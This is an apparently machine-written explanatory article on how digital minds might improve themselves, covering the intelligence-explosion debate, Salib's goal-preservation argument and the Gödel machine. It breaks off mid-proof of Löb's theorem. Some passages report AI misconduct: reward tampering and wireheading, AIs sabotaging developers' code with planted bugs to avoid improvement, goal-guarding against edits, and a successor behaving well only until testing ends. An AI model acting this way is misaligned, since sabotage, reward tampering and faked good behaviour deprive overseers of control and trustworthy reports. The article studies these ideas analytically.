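# How far digital minds could improve themselves by changing their own workings

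## What can be changed in a digital mind

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes two kinds. An upload is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain. Engineers would build an artificial general intelligence, and its psychology may have little in common with a human's. Nobody has made an upload. Today's AI systems may or may not count as minds, but they are the only working examples of what the parts of a digital mind might look like.

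Either kind of digital mind consists of program code and stored numbers, so whoever can write to the storage, possibly including the mind itself, can change the mind. Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own code, parameters, structure or goals, or to a copy of itself that then replaces it. Much of the interest in it goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine ability that leaves human ability far behind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with working out the related idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself and not only at some task. Whether improvements would build on one another in this way depends partly on which of its components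 a mind can change.

### The parts of an AI system

Most leading AI systems are built around a neural network, a very large calculation made by repeating one simple step. The network has layers of units, loosely called neurons. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. An algorithm sets the weights during training. Each time the network produces an output, the algorithm measures the error, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After enough repetitions, the network responds to patterns that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image network, early layers may pick up edges and later ones faces.

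A model's architecture is how many layers it has, what connects to what, and which calculation each layer performs. Most current general-purpose models are transformers, whose "attention" step works out how much each part of the input should count in processing the others. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers, according to its model card. Nearly every layer contains 896 "experts", which are parallel sub-networks. The model picks 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it uses only about 104 billion parameters at a given step.

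The training procedure, which produces a model's weights, consists of the data, the order of the stages and the rule for adjusting the weights. In pre-training, developers train the model on a very large amount of text and other material. The predecessor model in *Kimi K2* (2025) was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Post-training then adjusts the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. A finished model does not contain its training procedure and would still run if its developers deleted that procedure.

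The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary program code around the model that handles prompts, memory, tools and search. The safety report illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Engineers can replace the scaffold without changing the model's weights. On Moonshot's in-house coding test, Kimi K3 scored 72.9 with the company's own scaffold and 73.7 with Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold.

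### The parts of an upload

An upload would start from a brain instead of a training run. Its makers would record the brain's activity, map its wiring and build a model to match. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer very well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would hold the memory trace or report that there was none.

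The basic component is the simulated neuron. A simple version, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up incoming pulses until the total crosses a threshold, then sends a pulse. The much more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley version models the flow of electrically charged atoms through channels in the cell's membrane. Each connection between neurons, or synapse, has a strength. In some models the strength is constant, while in others a plasticity rule raises or lowers it according to recent firing. Parameters such as firing thresholds and channel behaviour govern all of these. Modellers tune them until the simulated activity matches recordings from the living brain, but where recordings are missing, many of the values remain guesswork. Nobody yet knows how much else an upload would need, such as hormones or the non-neuronal cells called glia.

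An upload's connection strengths correspond roughly to an AI model's weights, its wiring diagram to the architecture, and its plasticity rules to the learning procedure. But the plasticity rules would run all the time, whereas developers usually stop training an AI model before they release it.

### Six layers, from the surface down

The shallowest layer is memory and instructions, the text that the scaffold gives the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a language model distils a strategy file from each task and uses it in later ones. This requires only writable storage that persists between tasks, so it works even when the model's internals are hidden behind a company's paid interface. An upload could keep notes too, though most of its memories would presumably be stored in its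 connection strengths.

An AI agent can also change its scaffold code, or harness. Self-Harness, a system described in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), analyses an agent's failures, edits the harness and keeps the edits that pass regression tests, which check for new faults by rerunning tasks the agent could already do. The agent needs permission to change its program files, a place to run the result and a set of test tasks, but it does not need access to its weights. An upload's only scaffold would be any programs written to connect it to a simulated body or to tools.

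Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, for example by training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. Niu and colleagues list what a full update needs: access to every weight and to the error calculation, memory for the adjusting algorithm, reliable feedback and preferably a saved state to go back to. A less demanding method freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) points out that most open-weight releases leave the training data and complete procedure undisclosed or only partly documented. A model with only its own weights could adjust them but could not repeat the training run that produced them. For an upload, Sotala mentions edits that mimic a drug. This would mean resetting the parameters that govern how certain simulated receptors respond, which requires knowing which parameters those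 are.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a change to the architecture of a Korean model. In the new design, three of every four attention layers use a less demanding "linear" calculation, which let the model handle inputs of a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of the standard design. Old weights mostly do not fit a new architecture, so only about 2.3% of its parameters could take their starting values from the previous model, and the team trained the new model on 10 trillion tokens to learn the rest. A change of this kind therefore requires the network's source code, a vast body of data and enough computing power for something close to a complete training run. The equivalent in an upload would be a new region of simulated neurons, wired into the old ones.

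The next layer down is the learning procedure. Models trained with Muon, a rule for turning measured errors into weight changes, learned efficiently from each token, but their training was prone to instability. The Kimi team added a correction and named the result MuonClip. *Kimi K2* reports a full pre-training run with MuonClip and no sudden jumps in error. Experimenting at this layer requires the training code, the data and enough computing power for trial runs. The comparable edit in an upload would change a plasticity rule and affect everything the upload learned from then on.

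Goals come last because a mind uses them to judge every later change, including changes to the goals themselves. In an AI system, goals aren't stored in a separate file. They emerge from instructions and from whatever training rewarded, so one way to change them is to reward code that passes automatic tests instead of answers that human raters like. This requires control of the reward, everything that fine-tuning requires, and some way to check that the new behaviour is the intended one. For uploads, Sotala, drawing on Carl Shulman, gives the example of editing the brain state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue.

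### Learning, self-editing, successors and developers

Suppose a coding agent finds more bugs in December than it did in November. It may have learned through a fixed process that turned its experience into better notes or better weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns to grasp, whose grip improves while the process that improves it stays the same. Or the agent may have edited itself, for example by rewriting the function that decides which files to read, and then kept running as the revised program. It may instead have built a successor, a new model that it designed and trained to take over the job, leaving the old weights unchanged. Good's argument was about successors, and as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses, it does not require a single program to rewrite its own code. Or the developers may have installed a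 better model without the agent's involvement. Moonshot's engineers made this kind of change when they replaced Kimi K2's design. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the new design has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency, which is roughly the capability obtained for a given amount of training computation.

These categories overlap in practice. If the older Solar model had carried out the redesign itself, "successor" would describe the result better than "edited self", because about 98% of the parameters started afresh. Human involvement is also a matter of degree. Engineers already use AI to write research code and plan experiments, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a weak improvement loop. A claim that an AI "improved itself" therefore means little unless we know who proposed the change, who tested it and who decided to keep it.

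### When a loop counts as recursive

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which a change makes the system better at finding later changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes a name of its own, the improver. In slightly simplified notation, a round of improvement is

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

where X is the thing under revision, F the feedback on how it performed, I the improver and k the number of the round. X can get better for a hundred rounds while I stays exactly what it was. That is repeated optimisation. The loop becomes recursive when a round changes I and the changed I runs the next round.

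MetaRSI-v1, an automated AI-research system that Liu and colleagues discuss, can revise its own improver, which includes policies for updating the training data, the scaffold and the model. Its developers continued the same starting system twice on equal budgets, once with the revised improver and once with the old one. The next round gained 7.2 points with the revised improver and 4.9 with the old one, and after five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. This meets the definition of "recursive gain" in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), under which a successor makes a larger further improvement with the same resources, or a comparable one with less work. The result is still modest. The equal budgets left out the resources used to revise the improver, and the gain per round shrank on both paths, which shows that recursive improvement can slow down.

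### How the human case differs

People can change some of these layers easily and others almost not at all. Notebooks serve as memory, and tools and institutions as a scaffold. Schooling changes connection strengths, but only through experience, since no teacher can set a synapse's strength directly. For a few hours, caffeine alters how certain receptors respond. Neither schooling nor drugs redesign the brain's overall plan or the rules by which its synapses change, both of which come from genes and development. Sotala grants that humans have improved themselves recursively to a limited extent, through technology and social organisation, while the core of the brain has remained the same.

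Genewein and colleagues compare an AI system's code and design to human genes. Human ability has grown recently through culture and the division of labour because genetic change is slow, whereas an AI system's code and design can be edited quickly and in detail. They think design changes could therefore matter far more for AI than genetic changes have for humans since *Homo sapiens* appeared. This is uncertain, because a lot of improvement is evidently possible without changing the design. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by training on its own games with a fixed design, and humans got from stone tools to computers with much the same brain.

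### Copying, pausing and restoring

A digital mind could save a copy of itself before trying a change and return to that copy if the change went badly, which a person can't do with their brain. Its entire state is a finite list of numbers that a computer can read without altering them, whereas present methods of mapping a biological brain synapse by synapse destroy it. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include the memory state as well as the code, and that a program can halt for any length of time and then resume. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

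These properties make a controlled experiment possible. The mind, or someone acting for it, pauses the program, saves its state and starts two copies, one of them with an edit. Both get the same tasks. Given the same inputs and the same random numbers, identical copies should behave alike, so a difference in the results suggests that the edit caused it. If the edited copy does worse, the experimenter deletes it and restarts the saved one. Sotala imagines testing thousands or even millions of copies at once, each with a different modification, and wants the tests to be long because some faults would appear only late. Restoring a saved state can also be used instead of editing. An upload that saved itself while rested and motivated could return to that state whenever it tired, but it would lose whatever it had learned since.

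The available hardware limits how many copies can be tested at once. Restoring a backup reverses changes to the mind but not the effects of its actions, such as messages the edited copy has sent. Wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that its goals seem to be met when they are not, is a harder problem. Sotala's example is an upload that escapes the stress of its friends' deaths by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. Such a mind may no longer want to be repaired, so a backup protects it only if something other than the edited version decides when to use it.

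## The argument that self-editing minds would outrun fixed ones

A mind that can be edited, copied and restored becomes cleverer only if somebody finds edits that help, and the case for an intelligence explosion rests on the idea that a cleverer mind would find more of them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good did not think the first one would be easy to build, since its designers would have to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, or both.

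*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument in steps. Humans design a machine more intelligent than any human. That machine can design a better machine than humans can, and because humans designed it, it can design one better than itself. The sequence continues only if each new machine is better at design than whatever designed it. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

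Much depends on that assumption. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th generation. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which digital minds design faster computers, run on them, and so finish the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but a mind that was only slightly more intelligent than its designers and ran thousands of times faster would still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

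Some critics doubt that "intelligence" is a single measurable quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument works with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming. The question is then which other traits would increase with it. Scientific skill is a plausible candidate, and happiness is a much less plausible one.

### Improving the improver

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) calls the growth of human culture weak self-improvement, because knowledge builds on knowledge while the brains that produce it stay much the same. A "seed AI", designed to understand and modify itself, would undergo strong, or recursive, self-improvement.

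Yudkowsky expects plenty of room for improvement because evolution produced the human mind and can't plan ahead. Two mutations that help together but do harm separately will hardly ever spread, whereas an engineer can make both changes at once. Deliberate thought also evolved very late, so the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it.

The early stages might be slow. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, applies a fixed set of tricks and then stops. A more capable system could search for changes, but would have to multiply its computing power for each further small gain. Later it might always be able to find minor changes, though only its programmers could make it clever enough to notice new kinds of change. In the last of these stages, the system's own changes would let it see possibilities it had missed. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to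 do most of the work for much of this time, and warned against relying on an unintelligent program to build its own intelligence from nothing. In a 2006 mailing-list post, he wrote that many of the opinions in the paper had since changed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts more weight on how easy it would be to experiment. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, he imagines adding neurons to one area of an upload's cortex, or making the neurons there fire more readily, to see what happens. This would be far harder in a living brain. Copies of an AI program could also pool everything each had learned in the past hour. Bostrom doesn't expect the first uploads to be able to do this, because transferring memories directly requires minds that store them in a common format.

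### Sotala's three kinds of improvement

Sotala gives the most detailed account of what a digital mind might change, and groups the possible improvements under algorithms, mental modules and motives.

In the simplest case, an AI system finds a paper describing a faster version of an algorithm it uses and switches to it. To show how large the gain might be, Sotala cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Between 1988 and 2003, performance on a benchmark production-planning problem improved about 43 million-fold. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. This means that hardware performance doubled about every 18 months and algorithm performance about every year.

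The benchmark shows that widely used software can be thousands of times slower than it needs to be, but not that a mind's algorithms are equally wasteful. People can state a production planning problem exactly and check the answers, and the gain was in speed, not in the range of problems the software could handle. Sotala's other figure, an algorithmic gain of about 30,000-fold in mixed integer programming between 1991 and 2008, comes from the same branch of mathematics, so it broadens the evidence only slightly. Humans found these improvements, and neither figure shows whether one speed-up helped anyone find the next.

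A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, as parts of the human brain specialise in faces. Modules can be far more efficient than general reasoning because they exploit regularities in their own kind of problem. Bostrom points out that seeing takes a massive amount of computation but feels effortless because people have dedicated machinery for it, while textbook geometry takes effort because they have none for that. A digital mind might give itself similar machinery for engineering or business strategy.

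Sotala's most striking example is a sense for reading code, an idea from Yudkowsky. Human vision recognises a blue object as blue under yellow or red light, although the light reaching the eye is different. A "codic cortex" would do something similar for programs. For example, the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, can come from a function that calls itself or from a simple loop. The two programs look different, and a programmer has to work out that they do the same thing, but a mind with the new sense would see it immediately. Since then, language models have become strong programmers by training on large amounts of code, without anyone designing such a module for them, so a purpose-built sense may not be necessary. The proposal becomes recursive when a module designs other modules, and Sotala notes that any improvement to such a module would have an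 outsized effect.

The third thing a mind could change is its motives. An upload would have to remove boredom, whereas the designers of an AI system could leave it out. Changing motives is also the riskiest kind of edit, since it may make a mind worse at pursuing the goals it started with. Sotala suggests that such a mind might try to prove beforehand that a change leaves its goals intact, or test the change on copies of itself.

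These changes could reinforce one another. In Sotala's illustration, an AI system improves its pattern recognition, which lets it find inefficiencies in itself. Correcting them frees up processing time, which it can use to find more things to correct.

Sotala notes that most of these advantages, including new modules, the removal of biases and the transfer of skills between minds, depend to some degree on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. Engineers could design an AI system to be so and let it read its own design documents. Uploads would be harder to understand and modify, particularly if people learned to copy brains before they understood them. Chalmers doubts that better copying alone would take uploads beyond human level, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain isn't more intelligent, so some further method would be needed. Besides drug-like edits,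 Carl Shulman suggests imitating neurosurgery and genetic engineering.

### Whether a mind could understand itself

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher whose work Sotala discusses, thinks the condition may fail because the rules governing a mind's small parts may have no traceable connection to the behaviour of the whole. If so, nobody could work out from the rules which change would make the mind more intelligent, not even the mind itself reading its own source code.

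The best reply is that a digital mind could test changes on copies of itself without fully understanding how it works. According to Sotala, Loosemore himself allows for this through a systematic exploration of related designs. Present-day training is an even clearer example, since developers improve models by adjusting billions of weights without knowing what most of them do.

Blind trial needs many more copies when changes interact, though, and Loosemore's objection concerns such interactions. Testing 1,000 possible edits to a mind separately takes 1,000 copies. Testing every pair takes about half a million, and every set of three about 166 million. An experimenter who understands even a little about the mind can skip most of those combinations. So Loosemore's objection, if right, makes self-improvement slower and more dependent on hardware, but not impossible. The quality of the tests also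 matters, because a copy that scores well may have got worse at something the tests don't measure.

A related question, which Anna Salamon and colleagues named the "intelligibility of intelligence", is whether the core of general intelligence can be explained by a compact theory like relativity or is a bundle of special tricks. If there is a compact theory, one discovery might improve everything at once, but a bundle would have to be improved trick by trick, which Sotala expects to be difficult and slow.

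Yudkowsky argues for rapid improvement even though he, too, sees intelligence as a bundle. *Levels of Organization* describes it as many interdependent subsystems and blames "physics envy", the search for one simple principle, for much of AI's early failure. His argument depends on a further claim that some abilities are more central than others, so a gain in learning, or in self-improvement itself, tends to raise the rest. That is plausible, but it is a separate assumption, and a bundle of tricks could just as well have no central abilities.

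### Many small steps

The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds in a long exchange with Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson holds that progress consists mostly of many small innovations, which accumulate across many organisations and spread between them. On this view, a single project is unlikely to overtake everyone else through a few deep insights, and the rest of the world's discoveries will usually outweigh its own.

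But small steps can still add up quickly if one mind can take many of them. A million copies of a program could work on a million minor problems and share the results. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* similarly suggests that although the returns at each level of a system, from hardware to learning to the main algorithm, may fall off steeply, gains at about 30 sublevels could multiply. If every sublevel yielded 10 per cent and all the gains multiplied, the total would be about 17-fold. They won't all multiply, since making one part faster often just exposes a delay in another. Hanson is also still partly right, because a mind that advances by running many copies of itself needs hardware for them and has to compete for it.

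François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that the case for an intelligence explosion wrongly treats intelligence as a property of the brain alone. In his view, a person's ability also depends on a body, an environment and above all a civilisation, which supplies language, tools and accumulated knowledge. No single human brain has designed anything more intelligent than itself, and the other parts of this system soon limit the gains from improving one part. Chollet adds that science already builds on its own results, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has soared.

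Chollet's objection counts against a mind that tries to become far more intelligent by studying its own code alone. It is less effective against a digital mind that can read most of what civilisation has written down and work in a society of copies. Such a mind still can't look up the results of experiments that nobody has done, and thinking faster will give it only limited help where progress requires growing cells or building a factory.

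### Resistance to improvement

Bostrom's way of combining these considerations is a fraction, which David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the idea, sets out as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once an AI system contributes to its own design, its intelligence appears on both sides of the equation, and the pace of further improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

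Call intelligence I. Suppose that outside engineers supply a constant effort of 1, that the system adds an effort equal to I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then

dI/dt = a(1 + I) × I

where a is a constant that sets the pace. If the engineers worked alone, intelligence would grow exponentially, and Bostrom has it doubling every 18 months. Start the clock at I = 1, when the system contributes as much as the engineers do. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher just before the 18-month mark, and goes to infinity at 18 months. Constant recalcitrance would give ordinary exponential growth instead. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, growth would settle down to something close to a straight line.

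The intelligence explosion depends on improvement getting easier as the system improves. Bostrom's evidence is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If computing capacity kept doubling while the effort behind it stayed constant, improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that the effort rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

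This seems right as a criticism of the evidence from Moore's law, but Bostrom also gives more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify a newly made upload so that it ran faster, or let an AI system read the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these changes could bring quick gains, but sees no reason for the gains to continue indefinitely. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight might be all that is missing, which seems to Thorstad merely to restate the hope that recalcitrance is low.

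Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis is also weak. It relies on the example of Alan Turing, whose design ability Chalmers says was only slightly greater than an average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, and that Turing's design ability may have been more than slightly above average. Chalmers replies that the thesis needn't hold forever, or for every kind of mind, as long as it holds for one kind over enough generations to matter. That makes the thesis easier to satisfy, but someone still has to find a kind of mind for which it is true.

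One of Thorstad's more general reasons to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have taken the easy ones. This difficulty is part of the problem itself, so artificial researchers would face it too. A growing population of digital researchers might still outpace the growing difficulty, but that depends on how the two rates compare, which nobody can determine by reasoning alone.

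Bottlenecks may also limit how much faster a mind can become. If nine-tenths of a computation can run arbitrarily fast and one-tenth can't speed up at all, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Sotala uses this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to explain why adding processors may not make a mind think much faster, but also gives the standard answer that extra computing power that can't solve a problem sooner may still solve a larger one in more detail. A self-editing mind could also rearrange its work to avoid the slow part if it controlled how that work was done, but it would have less control over mining, power stations and chip factories.

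Physical limits are a less persuasive objection. They surely exist, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near them, and it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached them. Thorstad argues more persuasively that a system will meet temporary limits, such as overheating chips, long before it reaches the final one, and will lose time getting around each.

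Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence rises more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But this comparison depends heavily on the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies the odds against the same opponent by roughly ten, and linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers, on the other side, concedes the equivalent problem that an argument which works on one scale of intelligence will fail on some rescaled version. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute by choosing a scale. The dispute depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which chess ratings don't measure.

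Nearly all of these objections are to growth by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad accepts that research could carry AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge despite diminishing returns. A self-editing mind might therefore become much more capable than an otherwise identical mind that couldn't edit itself, and then level off.

### Whether a mind would want to change

Even a mind that could improve itself might not do so. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion, more likely than diminishing returns.

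The usual view is that almost any goal gives a mind a reason to improve itself, since a more capable mind is better at achieving nearly anything. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this view and adds that an AI's idea of an improvement may not be ours. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that the same reasoning gives a mind grounds to protect its goals. For example, an agent that loves books should refuse an edit that would make it enjoy burning them, because the result would be terrible by its present goals, even if its future self might be perfectly content.

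Wireheading seems like an exception, but whether it would tempt a mind depends on what the mind wants. If an upload wants its friends to be alive, a delusion that they are alive doesn't satisfy that want, and the upload can see this before making the edit. If it mainly wants relief from grief, the delusion works very well. Likewise, an AI system has a reason to tamper with the counter that records clean rooms if it wants a high count, but not if it wants the rooms to be clean. People want both sorts of thing at once, and presumably still would as uploads.

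Goal preservation may also give an AI a reason not to improve itself at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved AI would endanger its original in the same way a superhuman AI would endanger people. The argument applies to any system that acts as if it had goals and took account of threats to them, even if it doesn't literally want or fear anything.

Suppose an AI that makes paper clips trains a more capable successor. If it gives the successor a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will eventually compete, and the successor will win. Giving the successor the same training objective also creates a stronger rival if that objective credits each system only for the paper clips it makes itself.

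Salib argues that the AI may not be able to avoid this by having both systems share a single objective, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system, because a trained system may not care about its objective. Training rewards whatever goes along with success, and the system may come to pursue that instead. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use. The paper-clip maker might similarly have come to value bending metal. Retraining it on the same objective could produce a system that values casting metal, which makes more paper clips but is a disaster by the original system's values. The original also can't hand over its real goals, because they are spread across billions of weights that nobody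 knows how to read.

Salib thinks that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing this danger, improving itself, and making sure that a successor shares its goals. If it learned to control a successor's goals before it could improve itself, it would have no reason to wait. Salib thinks that order is unlikely because most people can grasp the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has yet solved the problem of giving a more capable system the right goals. An AI would probably gain the abilities in the same order, so Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

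AIs that are reluctant to be improved may have no say in the matter. Developers choose what to train, and they already use AI systems to write research code and plan experiments, as Genewein and colleagues describe. A reluctant AI would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib considers sabotage, and suggests that a few capable AIs might cooperate to put bugs in their developers' code. That is a strong assumption to base a prediction on. There is also a selection effect, because if some AIs worry about their successors' goals and others don't, the ones that don't will improve first. Chalmers notes that a single AI that greatly valued creating better AIs might be enough, if it came before any others that could restrain it.

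The argument applies most strongly to retraining, which alters weights and perhaps goals along with them. An AI has much less to fear from a new search tool or a tidier notes file. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be relatively safe, though a mind that became thousands of times faster might change its priorities anyway. A mind that copied itself would be creating competitors if its goal referred to itself ("maximise the metal that I bend").

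Backups have the same weakness here as against wireheading because, as Salib told commenters, a successor with new goals would not want to go back. The original could stay in charge and test the successor in confinement, but a successor that understood the test could behave well until it was over. It would be better if a mind could prove that its successor would keep its goals, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes such a proof difficult.

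### Quantities that need measuring

By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to think the debate needed more precision. Both sides cited the same history, from the evolution of the human brain to Moore's law and chess programs, but drew different conclusions from it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that each side write down a curve for the return on investment in thinking, meaning how much ability a mind gains from a given amount of cognitive work and how much of that ability it can put into the next round of work. Each side could then say which curves past observations rule out.

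The concept of intelligence does not determine the shape of that curve. It is consistent with both the proportionality thesis and Thorstad's diminishing returns, and with both rising and falling recalcitrance. Nor does it determine how easy minds are to modify, on which Sotala's advantages depend, or whether retraining usually changes a system's goals. The answers may well differ between an upload and a neural network, or between a notes file and a learning rule.

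## What theorems say about a program that rewrites itself

Testing edits on copies leaves some risk each time, and the risks add up. If every edit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining a mind's goals, the goals have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 edits. Proofs don't accumulate risk in this way, because a conclusion that follows from true assumptions is true however many edits came before it. Several researchers have therefore asked whether a program could rewrite itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

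### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine starts with a program whose two parts run side by side. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite the whole program, including the proof searcher.

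The searcher works from a list of axioms. Some describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory. Others give the text of p, the permitted assumptions about the machine's surroundings, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. A program can print its own text, so p can contain a description of itself without an infinite regress. The last axioms define a utility function, u, such as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, minus a penalty for the time it spends thinking.

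The searcher then runs a long series of small programs, each of which writes out a possible rewrite and tries to build a proof about it line by line. The only instructions for adding a line are ones that insert an axiom, apply a valid rule of inference or record what part of the machine's memory currently contains, so an invalid proof can't arise. The search ends when the last line has this form:

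u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(leave p alone and go on searching)

The machine switches to the rewritten program if time t hasn't already passed. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the utility function, but only if the change is an improvement as measured by the old utility function.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a machine that follows this rule won't take a small gain now if waiting has higher expected utility. Schmidhuber proves each rewrite "globally optimal" in this sense, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. Each rewrite is compared only with what this searcher would have found using these axioms and this hardware, and there may never be a rewrite at all. Utility is also defined as the axioms describe it, so if the axioms were consistent but wrong about the world, the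 machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite had high utility.

Some useful proofs might be short. To show that it should double the speed of one of its subroutines, for example, the machine only has to prove that the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the time spent on the change. It doesn't have to calculate its expected reward with and without the change.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that does anything useful, and one reason is how long the search could take. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their length, giving more to shorter ones. A theorem guarantees that it needs at most a constant multiple of the time the best such program would take. But if the best program is 20 instructions long and there are 50 possible instructions, that constant is 50²⁰, or about 10³⁴. At a billion billion steps a second, the search could take 300 million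 years even if that program needed only one step.

Choosing the axioms is also difficult. Engineers can describe a chip exactly, but a coding assistant's environment includes its users, and nobody knows how to write axioms about them that are both true and strong enough to prove much.

These limits come from a lack of computing power and knowledge. Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets an absolute limit, because it shows that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would have to pass over every real improvement that it couldn't prove to be one. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because humans "cannot do much either" without a proof. That seems wrong, since engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested but could never prove to be improvements, and later systems named after Gödel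 also test their changes.

### Why a program can't simply trust its equal

A machine that keeps a proof searcher after a rewrite will rewrite itself again. Schmidhuber considers it a strength of the design that one proof covers all these rewrites, but then the old program must have grounds for believing whatever the new one will prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff pointed out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) that the obvious grounds are not available.

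Imagine a robot in a hospital pharmacy that hands out a drug only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that doing so is safe. The robot wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's decisions in advance, because if it could work them all out it wouldn't need a successor. So it needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves to be safe is safe. For every statement P of this kind, T would have to prove:

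if T proves P, then P

By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that T already proves. The proof starts by supposing that T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P". Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to □L → P. In words, L is "if T proves this sentence, then P".

1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent statement □L → P.
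2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it does, because a proof is a finite object that T can check. So T proves □L.
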